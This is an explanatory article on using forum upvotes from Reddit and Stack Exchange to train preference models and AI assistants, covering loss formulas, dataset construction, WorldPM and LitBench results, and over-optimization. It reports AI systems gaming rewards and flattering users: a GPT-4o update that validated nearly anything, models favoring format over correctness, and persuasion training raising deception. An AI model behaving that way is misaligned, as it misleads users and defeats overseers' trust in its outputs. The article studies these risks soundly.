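# Risks of optimizing assistants toward what online communities upvote

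## How votes on forums become a training reward

Reddit, Stack Exchange and similar websites let readers vote contributions up or down, and the vote totals largely determine what later visitors see first. The totals are also a vast public record of which texts people preferred. Companies that build AI assistants need such records because they train their systems partly on human preferences, and paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive. Since 2021, several developers have used forum votes alongside the comparisons they pay for.

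Forum members may upvote an answer because it is right and clear, but also because it sounds confident, is funny, or repeats what most of them already believed. Training that rewards resemblance to popular answers may pass on all of these traits, and an assistant that has learned to please crowds might go on to flatter its user. Researchers disagree about how far this happens. Some think models learn a fairly general sense of quality from votes, others think they learn to seek approval, and some hold that votes make good training data once corrected for known distortions. Much depends on where the votes enter the training and what comes after them.

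### The model that writes and the model that scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is not always an answer, so developers train the model further by rewarding answers that people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. People would take far too long to judge every attempt, so a second model stands in for them, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. This second model is the *preference model*, which many papers call a reward model. It is usually a language model too, but developers replace its last layer, which would otherwise pick the next word, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer.

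Nobody tells the preference model what number an answer deserves. It learns from pairs in which one answer beat another, by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A scores $r_A$ and answer B scores $r_B$, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then penalizes the model according to how improbable it had made the actual result:

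$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

When the model scores the better answer two points higher than the worse one, this loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the better answer scores two points lower, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong change its weights the most.

The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won. If confident answers win more often than hesitant ones, a model can lower its loss by giving confident answers higher scores, whether or not they were more often correct. It can do the same with any feature that helps predict the winner.

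### Turning threads into pairs

Paid workers can compare pairs of answers directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how people chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. A forum thread has several answers, each with a vote total from different readers, some of whom may have read only one of the answers, so the developer has to infer a comparison that perhaps no one made.

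The practice goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave every Stack Exchange answer a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions where all the scores tied, and got 5.8 million training pairs.

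*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used a simpler rule. It subtracted downvotes from upvotes, counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, and labeled the answer with the higher score as better, however small the difference. In one of its published training examples, from a Stack Exchange site for freelancers, a beginner asks where to look for paid work in web design. The answer with 11 upvotes warns that specialists need broad knowledge and advises starting with small jobs. The answer with 8 suggests building a portfolio by making sample pages for friends and volunteer groups. A reader could reasonably prefer either, but this pair trains the preference model to rate the 11-vote answer higher.

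Under Anthropic's rule the same answers score 4 and 3, since $\log_2 12$ is about 3.6 and $\log_2 9$ about 3.2, so the 11-vote answer wins there as well. Suppose, though, that the asker had accepted the 8-vote answer. It would then score 4 too, and Anthropic's rule would drop the pair, while WorldPM's rule would still put the 11-vote answer ahead, by 11 to 9. Other combinations split the rules further apart:

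| Answer A | Answer B | Anthropic's rule | WorldPM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 votes | 8 votes | A wins, 4 to 3 | A wins, 11 to 8 |
| 11 votes | 8 votes, accepted | tie at 4, no pair | A wins, 11 to 9 |
| 10 votes | 5 votes | tie at 3, no pair | A wins, 10 to 5 |
| 10 votes | 5 votes, accepted | B wins, 4 to 3 | A wins, 10 to 6 |

In the last row, the two datasets would yield opposite preferences from the same thread because Anthropic's scale is logarithmic. One extra point on that scale is worth roughly a doubling of the votes, so the asker's judgment can outweigh that of many other voters. In WorldPM, the asker is one voter among the rest. Neither rule carries the size of the lead into the training loss, so once two answers are paired, a lead of three votes counts as much as a lead of three hundred.

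For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and comments from bots, and took posts only from a whitelist of subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. This left 1.1 million pairs. The whitelist includes AskHistorians, askscience and changemyview, where long and careful answers are the custom, as well as Showerthoughts, GetMotivated and mildlyinteresting, where a witty or uplifting line probably does better. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the repaired text labelled as better. The Wikipedia pairs don't involve votes, so about five sixths of the whole mixture is based on votes.

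The Anthropic researchers also turned each pair of texts into two new pairs. In one, the winning text labelled "good" is preferred to the same text labelled "bad". In the other, the losing text labelled "bad" is preferred to the same text labelled "good". This trained the preference model to tell good answers from bad ones instead of placing them on a fine scale. The researchers found that this training carried over better to other tasks. They suspected that a model trained on a forum's detailed ranking would have to unlearn it when the next dataset ranked things differently.

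Wang and colleagues settled on about 15 million pairs, all from Stack Exchange, after a trial in which pairs from Reddit and Quora performed worse. Most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply, so they yield no pairs. The training data therefore over-represents questions that attracted several answers and enough votes to rank them.

### What the score does to the policy

The simplest way to use a preference model is *best-of-N sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to the same question, the preference model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The method can therefore only choose among answers the policy might have written anyway. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 answers when they collected data this way.

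Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. Over many thousands of rounds the policy drifts toward whatever the preference model scores highly, including things that hardly ever appeared in the original pairs. To hold it back, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*:

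$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, $\text{policy}_0$ is the policy before this training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy has moved from $\text{policy}_0$. If every answer the policy now writes is 20 times as likely as it was before, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward penalizes this divergence.

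That penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues set its weight, $\lambda$, to 0.001 and report that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 of a point, the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. They add that the penalty may have been unnecessary. An approximation they cite puts the divergence from picking the best of 16 answers at only about 2.8. Reinforcement learning can therefore exploit a preference model's quirks much further than best-of-N sampling can. The Qwen team's 2023 chat models used a weight of 0.04 and Meta's Llama 2 used 0.005 or 0.01, but both teams rescaled their rewards first, so the figures are not directly comparable.

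Pursuing the score too far leads to *over-optimization*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the score typically keeps climbing while the quality it stands for improves, levels off and then declines. In one of his examples, a model learns to write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. He distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. In over-optimization, the model does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

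Bai and colleagues tested when a policy starts to exploit flaws in its preference model. They split their comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, then trained policies against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model supplying the reward scored the policy higher than the independent one did. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that both models may share the same faults, which the test would miss. This matters a great deal for votes. If voters throughout a forum favor a confident tone, two preference models trained on separate halves of its threads will both reward that tone, and their scores will keep agreeing as the policy's answers sound more and more confident.

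### Four routes from votes to an assistant

Votes can influence an assistant before any preference model exists, by filtering its pretraining text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. Askell and colleagues list OpenWebText, a public re-creation of that collection, among the smaller parts of their pretraining data. Here, votes only determine whether a page is included. The model learns to predict the page with no score attached, and the rest of its training comes afterwards.

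*Preference model pretraining* gives votes a more direct role. The developer trains the preference model on millions of vote pairs, then on a smaller set of comparisons made under guidelines, and then uses it to train the policy. Anthropic introduced the method in 2021, and Bai and colleagues applied it to the preference models behind their assistant. The Qwen team has done the same with WorldPM, tuning it on in-house comparisons and then using it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The team has also released WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback, which other researchers can use as a ready-made reward. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) includes this version as a baseline and reports that it was trained on 15 million forum pairs, then on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers.

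Two technical reports describe the same sequence without mentioning votes. The Qwen team's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a vast set of comparisons for the pretraining stage but does not give their origin. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes using public preference datasets for that stage. The method's name therefore does not prove that forum votes were used.

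Meta mixed votes with its other preference data instead of training on them in a separate stage. For the preference models behind its chat assistant, *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,038,480 comparisons from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from Reddit, along with 1,418,091 that Meta collected itself. Votes made up 38% of all the comparisons available. Their share of the training mix for helpfulness was probably lower, since Meta used all of its own helpfulness data and only sampled from the rest. Meta first used the outside data as a stopgap while it collected its own annotations, then kept it because it saw no harm and thought that variety might make the preference model harder to exploit. The finished helpfulness model matched the choices of Reddit's voters on 80% of test pairs and those of Meta's own annotators on 63%. The Reddit pairs may have been easier to judge, but the model used to assign rewards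 clearly still reflected the voters' preferences.

The Reddit pairs in that mix came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has since become widely used. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which tests new ways of aligning models on four of the dataset's subreddits, reports that SHP holds 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), SHP supplies 198,556 of the 749,702 pairs used to train a public preference model called UltraRM, a little over a quarter. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists SHP as one of eight sources in a pooled collection called RLHFlow. A developer who downloads such a pool gets Reddit's votes with it, perhaps without having decided to use them.

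The worry is clearest for a *vote-based reward*, where a preference model trained only on votes steers the policy directly. The documented uses of this kind of reward are experiments. Wang and colleagues tested what WorldPM had learned from votes by having versions trained only on forum pairs choose the best of 256 answers from a Qwen model. None of the developers above describes releasing an assistant trained on such a reward.

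Votes can also select answers for a model to imitate. In Meta's 2023 LIMA experiment, 400 of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were highly voted answers from Stack Exchange. In the less direct method that *Llama 2* describes, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the preference model chose the best, and Meta trained the policy to reproduce it. Meta used only this method for the first four rounds, then added reinforcement learning on top of it. The smaller Llama 2 chat models imitated answers chosen from the largest model's output, so any influence the votes had on those choices reached the smaller models through one more step.

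### How much training comes after the votes

Preference models usually train on far more comparisons from votes than from the later stage. Anthropic's mixture held 6.9 million vote pairs, and Bai and colleagues then collected about 162,000 comparisons from paid workers, roughly one for every forty vote pairs. For the released WorldPM model, the ratio is one to 150. Counts alone overstate the votes' influence, because the later comparisons make the final adjustments to the preference model's scores and concern the kind of text an assistant writes. However, Askell and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for the later stage than for the votes, so each step in that stage changed the model less.

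The policy is then trained on the preference model's scores, not on the votes themselves. In the sequence Anthropic and Qwen describe, a preference learned from forum votes can reach users only if it survives the tuning of the preference model and the policy then learns to exploit it during reinforcement learning. The process was shorter for Llama 2's chat models, because votes were still part of the training data when the preference model was finished. These models are the clearest documented case of a publicly released assistant whose reward came partly from forum votes.

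Developers now rely less on the preference model in some areas. Wang and colleagues note that automatic checks now provide accurate rewards for mathematics and code, and that developers increasingly use document retrieval to judge factual claims. In their account, the preference model remains indispensable for subjective matters, where no one can write down a rule for the right answer. These include tone, humor, tact, and whether to agree with a user or contradict them.

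## The case that votes teach a general sense of quality

Wang and colleagues at Qwen and Fudan University, who built WorldPM, make the strongest claim for forum votes. They believe that people in very different communities largely agree on what makes one answer better than another, and that a big enough model can learn this shared standard from enough votes. They also distrust the usual approach of training a preference model on the judgments of a few paid annotators, because they think it teaches the model the tastes of a small group, whereas votes record choices that a great many people made voluntarily.

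In its notes on the released model *WorldPM-72B*, the Qwen team answers two objections. The first is that a pair of answers carries very little information, since it only records which one won. The team replies that next-word prediction also seems to provide little information, yet a model can't do it well without learning how language works. Likewise, the team argues, a model that correctly predicted 90% of the choices in a preference dataset would have to learn something fairly universal about what people prefer. The second objection is that forum votes are noisy. The team replies that real people cast them, usually for some reason, so a large model may find order in votes that look random to a human reader. On this view, the training signal can be sparse and imprecise as long as it is "reasonable and challenging", although the model would learn faster from a denser, cleaner one.

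The analogy with language does not show what the model would learn. To predict votes well, it must learn whatever voters respond to, which could be accuracy, wit or the customs of one forum. *PrefPalette* (2025), a system for predicting which Reddit comments people prefer, exceeded 90% accuracy on two subreddits, r/AskHistorians (91.6%) and r/confession (91.8%). Both have well-established norms, and the system outperformed its rivals most in such communities. High accuracy within a forum may therefore come from learning that forum's norms. Qwen's case needs evidence that the model's judgment carries over to texts that no forum member voted on.

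### Fifteen million pairs, three patterns

Wang and colleagues looked for that evidence by training Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair only once. During training, they measured the loss on twelve test sets that did not come from Stack Exchange.

Three of the test sets contain answers with hidden flaws. Some answers contain a planted factual error, and others read well but are incomplete or off topic. On these sets, the loss for all three models followed a power law, falling by roughly the same proportion with each doubling of the training data. WorldPM reached about 90% accuracy on two of the sets with no training beyond the votes. Preference models are known for giving high scores to polished answers that are wrong, and Wang and colleagues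 suggest that the cause may simply be too little training data.

The results of the tests with planted errors are the best evidence that votes teach a general sense of quality, because they bear directly on the fear that votes reward style over substance. But the planted errors are probably the kind that knowledgeable voters would catch. The tests don't show how the model handles a mistake that most of a forum's members share.

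Six more test sets have answers that a program or an answer key can check. They cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and whether an answer followed its instructions. Results on these sets depended heavily on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six. The middle one improved a little on basic programming and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder material, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved on all six. Votes can hardly teach a model chemistry, so the largest model presumably knew much of the material already and learned from the votes to give correctness more weight. Wang and colleagues similarly describe large models as needed to "elicit preferences for objective knowledge".

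The researchers also report a sudden drop in the largest model's training loss late in the run, after about 12.6 million pairs. At the same time, the gradients, which set the size of each adjustment to the model, spiked and then settled. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. It happened once in one run, so it is weak evidence for that interpretation.

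The last three test sets record the opinions of visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots), trained annotators in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 working from guidelines. On these sets, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, and the largest model did no better than the middle-sized one.

That is a problem for the case, because Wang and colleagues think subjective matters are where developers still need preference models. They write that progress there depends less on adding forum data than on better ways of annotating and modeling preferences.

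They attribute the flat results to the way a subjective verdict blends many qualities, such as usefulness, relevance and brevity. A model can move closer to the judges on some of these and further away on others, leaving overall agreement unchanged. They also think that some of the judges were wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, a visitor asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The visitor preferred an answer that claimed to prove this over one that gave a correct counterexample, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the correct answer at 0.76 and the wrong one at −1.84, which amounts to 93% confidence in the right choice. In a second example, the visitor chose a short piece of code that could not work over a longer one that did, and WorldPM again ranked them correctly.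 In both examples, though, the correct answer is also much longer, so a model that simply favored length would have made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues report safety results separately from the twelve sets, and these also did not improve steadily. The model learned to handle harmful requests well and then leveled off. Its loss on harmless questions that only sound dangerous rose late in training, which the researchers interpret as growing caution. They suggest that a question about weapons in a video game, for instance, might look risky because the answer could apply to real weapons.

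### Length first, then something else

Wang and colleagues then asked how much the models had relied on superficial features, choosing length and formatting because both are easy to count. On Stack Exchange pairs held back from training, they measured how closely the voters' choices and the models' choices each followed length. Their measure, the phi coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. If voters picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 40%, it would be about 0.2, the difference between the two shares.

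Voters somewhat favored longer answers. The models favored them more strongly, especially early in training. This excess shrank with more data and larger models but did not disappear.

The researchers also split the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had more votes. Very early in training, the model was right in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. A model that judged only by length would score 100% and 0%, so this one had already learned something else, though not much. As training continued, the 57% figure rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the 82% figure stayed about the same.

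The two results matter more together than separately, because a model that merely gave less weight to length would have gained on the pairs won by shorter answers and lost on those won by longer ones. This model gained on one group without losing on the other, so it must have learned some other feature of the answers that predicts votes. The measurements don't identify that feature. It could be correctness, but a confident tone would produce the same result if voters reward it. Wang and colleagues controlled only for length and formatting, and they acknowledge that emotional preferences and cultural tendencies are harder to capture. They did not test for sycophancy or political slant.

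To find out whether style explained the flat results on subjective tests, they refitted the comparison for each test set as

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

where $D$ is the gap between the two answers' scores and $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that best predict the judges' choices. If the judges like long answers, $\beta$ absorbs that taste, and the result then depends on how well the model's scores account for the rest.

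This correction barely changed the results for HelpSteer2's trained annotators but changed them considerably for Chatbot Arena's visitors and for GPT-4. The change grew with training and model size, as one would expect if WorldPM was moving away from a taste that these judges had. The largest model now generally beat the middle one, though it still trailed slightly on GPT-4's judgments. More training data still brought no improvement. Style therefore explains part of the puzzle. Wang and colleagues leave the rest open, but they suspect that the preferences WorldPM learned conflict with the judges' in other ways.

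A more practical test used best-of-N sampling, with WorldPM picking from 256 answers to each question. Its picks became shorter on average as it trained on more votes, and the 72-billion-parameter version picked shorter answers than the 7-billion one. Results varied by benchmark. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge's instructions favor concise answers, they kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions are only to choose the best output from a human perspective and uncorrected scores closely follow length, the largest model peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

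At least in this setting, training on votes did not produce a preference for padding, one of the most common ways for a policy to exploit its preference model. But picking the best of 256 answers is only mild optimization. By the approximation that Bai and colleagues used, it moves a policy by a divergence of about 5.5, far less than reinforcement learning can. Good scores on test sets don't settle the matter either. The Qwen team itself had warned in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that a preference model with higher benchmark scores does not necessarily produce a better policy. WorldPM did help in the team's own reinforcement learning, but only after further tuning on other comparisons, so those gains are weak evidence about votes alone.

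### Which forum the votes come from

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and testing the copies on five benchmarks. They did the same with pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model judged correctly. Guessing would get 50%. The last row shows ArmoRM, a public preference model that the researchers used for comparison.

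| Training data | Arena visitors' choices | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

The Stack Exchange model beat ArmoRM on two of the five benchmarks, although it was trained only on votes from a question-and-answer site and the benchmarks concern chatbots. Arena visitors' choices are hard for any model to predict. Athene-70B, a leading preference model ten times the size, scored 66.4%.

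In the most striking result, a model trained on votes on mathematical proofs and calculations judged general conversation almost as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. Models trained only on Stack Overflow, the programming site, or only on the remaining 170 or so smaller sites also performed about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences don't depend much on the topic, but they also write that users "within the same forum community" show consistent preferences, which suggests a narrower explanation. All these sites share a voting system, a style of moderation and a custom of answering the question directly. The model trained on mathematics may have learned what Stack Exchange users consider a good answer, which happens to suit an assistant.

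Small differences in votes were about as informative as large ones. Models trained on pairs separated by only one or two votes predicted Arena visitors' choices about as well as those trained on pairs separated by 11 or more (63.1% against 62.5%). The close pairs led to worse results on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but better results on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). This supports Qwen's argument that votes that look like noise still carry a signal, and it helps justify WorldPM's practice of treating a one-vote lead like any other.

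A model trained on Reddit's votes did worse than one trained on Stack Exchange's on every benchmark, by 17 points on RMB and nearly 12 on RM-Bench, and it predicted Arena visitors' choices only slightly better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues credit Stack Exchange's strict quality control for its more reliable data, and their attempts to filter doubtful pairs out of that data gained little. If they are right, the model learned some of its sense of quality from moderators as well as voters. WorldPM's favorable results therefore don't automatically extend to preference models trained partly on Reddit, such as Llama 2's.

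*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, makes a parallel case with citations in place of votes. It starts from David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The researchers collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Versions trained only on computer science papers still did better than the untrained models in other fields, and overall accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters. The version trained on all fields also improved at predicting peer reviewers' scores, from 65.3% to 79.4%.

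Two details weaken the parallel with quality. The same training improved predictions of Altmetric scores, which measure online attention, by almost as much (from 70.5% to 82.6%), so a model that learns what gets cited evidently also learns something about what gets noticed. Tong and colleagues also count a prediction as correct only if the model picks the same paper when the two swap places. Some untrained models often fail this check, and one scored 1.6% on the reviewers' pairs, far below chance. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answering more consistently.

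They then used their citation-trained model as the reward for training a policy that proposes research ideas. Three other AI models preferred the trained policy's ideas to those it proposed before training in 81.5% of cases. When an ordinary model without citation training supplied the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so learning from citations added 8.5 points. Citations also reflect more expertise than votes, because the people who give them work in the field.

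### Votes on short stories

Reddit's votes seem to be a better guide on a task where popularity is closer to what is being measured. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) draws on r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit whose members post short stories in response to prompts and vote on them. Stories have no answer key, so most developers ask a general-purpose language model to judge them. The Stanford researchers wanted to know whether a smaller model trained on votes could judge them better.

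The researchers used only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes and the winner led by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later of the two, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

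The best model trained on these pairs matched the voters' choices on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model in the 2025 tests, matched them on 73%. The test set has remained in use; *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, includes it among seven benchmarks for AI judges.

How the pairs were selected mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained a small model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and its accuracy stalled at 65%. Another copy, trained on 1.03 million pairs selected with regard to time but not length, reached 70% and preferred the longer story in most cases. Both sets were many times larger than the carefully selected one. This counts against the idea that a model will learn to ignore the noise in votes if it sees enough of them, although a model with 1 billion parameters may be too small for a fair test.

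Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the trained model's judgments held up beyond Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the trained model picked the best and the worst, and paid readers in the United States and Britain compared them. The revised version of the paper reports that readers agreed with the model's ranking 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for a choice between the best and the worst of 64 stories, even though readers of fiction disagree too much for any model to get close to 100%. On five outside tests of writing quality, which mostly involve edited drafts of AI-written text, the model scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. The model had learned something about which stories people on Reddit like, but rather little of that carried over to other kinds of writing.

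To find out what the model had learned, the researchers looked for features that distinguish winning stories from losing ones. Winners more often included a protagonist's inner thoughts, self-referential storytelling, and witty, ironic or darkly humorous dialogue. Losers more often had long passages of world-building or stayed within a single first-person perspective. A simple model built on such features predicted 61.2% of the votes correctly. Its improvement over guessing was less than half the full model's, so much of what the full model relies on remains unidentified.

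Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes reflect real literary qualities. In the 50 pairs they read themselves, the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. But they also list humor among the things that can attract upvotes regardless of a story's merit. A good joke is arguably part of a short story's merit, but it is much less clear that a preference model should reward one in an answer about a drug's side effects.

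## The case that training on votes teaches models to seek approval

The case against using votes as a reward is that people upvote answers for their *appeal* as well as their quality. Appeal here means whatever wins approval without making an answer better. A preference model trained on votes learns a score that combines the two, because nothing in the comparison pairs separates them. Training a policy on that score then increases whichever is easier to increase. Often that will be appeal, since a model can sound confident in any answer but can't easily learn more chemistry. "Seeking approval" is shorthand for this drift and does not imply that the model has a motive.

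### The argument in numbers

An answer's score can be modeled as $r = q + a$, where $q$ is its quality and $a$ its appeal. Both vary among the answers a policy might write to one question. If they are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variance 1 for quality and 4 for appeal, the score has variance 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

Now apply best-of-N sampling with 16 answers. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 3.9 points above average. With normal distributions, the expected gain in quality is

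$$\text{gain in } q = 1.77 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(q, r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

and the same formula with $a$ in place of $q$ gives the gain in appeal. Here $\text{Cov}(q,r)$ is 1 and $\text{Cov}(a,r)$ is 4, so quality rises by about 0.8 and appeal by about 3.2. The user gets a somewhat better answer and a much more pleasing one.

Suppose instead that appeal and quality conflict, with a covariance of −1.2 (a correlation of −0.6), perhaps because the policy's most assured answers tend to be wrong. Then $\text{Cov}(q,r)$ is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, and the score's variance is $1 + 4 - 2.4 = 2.6$. Expected quality falls by about 0.2, but appeal still rises by about 3.1. The score therefore rises by 2.8, and a developer who watches only the score would think the run had succeeded.

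The sign of the change depends on $\text{Cov}(q,r)$, which equals $\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q,a)$. Selection therefore lowers expected quality exactly when

$$\text{Cov}(q, a) < -\text{Var}(q)$$

Quality falls only if its correlation with appeal is below $-\text{SD}(q)/\text{SD}(a)$, which is −0.5 in this example. At −0.4, quality would still rise slightly. If appeal varies less than quality does, no correlation is negative enough to lower quality. The modest version of the argument, in which most of the improvement goes into appeal, therefore requires only a large spread in appeal. The severe version, in which answers get worse, also requires a fairly strong conflict between appeal and quality.

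The relevant variances are among the policy's own answers. On an easy question where every draft is correct, the drafts hardly vary in quality, so differences in their preference model scores come almost entirely from manner.

### Who makes the argument

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture accompanying his textbook, Lambert explains the last step with his intuition that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move". He was discussing an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025, three days after releasing it. A reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards.

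A small controlled experiment supports him. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. When the two rewards were simply added together, the model concentrated on the format and reached 52% accuracy. A method that discouraged this focus reached 56%, with slightly worse formatting. The imbalance came from adding an easy reward to a hard one, since neither was faulty on its own.

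*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces flattery to the preferences of the people who compare answers. If they favor agreement, an accurate preference model will too. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and reports that small gains in performance consistently came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used Reddit karma as the reward and attributes the resulting loss of factual accuracy to "the reward signal itself", though it also reports benefits.

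### Answers that no voter ever saw

In the worked example, drawing more answers increases the gain or loss in quality but never turns one into the other. Over-optimization, where quality first rises and then falls, must therefore also have another cause.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers let a preference model with 6 billion parameters stand in for them. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

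$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-N sampling, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $\alpha/\beta$ the policy scores worse than it did at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

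Gao and colleagues also derive the proportional split used above, for the case where a preference model's error is independent of quality, and point out that this kind of error alone could never make quality fall. They attribute the decline mainly to policies producing answers unlike any the preference model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the preference model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

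The same could happen with votes on tone. On a well-moderated forum, a confident answer may often come from someone who knows the subject, since experts find it easier to write confidently and other members vote down confident nonsense. Confidence then predicts votes partly because it accompanies knowledge. A policy can produce confident answers without the knowledge, and voters never ranked large numbers of answers like that. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a preference model's accuracy on benchmark pairs may be misleading, since during training the model scores only what the current policy writes.

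Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this with Reddit votes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to stand in for the voters, using 21,000 story pairs from LitBench, and its choices matched the voters' on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller preference models on the stand-in's choices. For each prompt, a policy wrote two stories, a smaller model picked one, and the policy was trained to favor the pick. Throughout training, the researchers used the stand-in to compare stories from different stages and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

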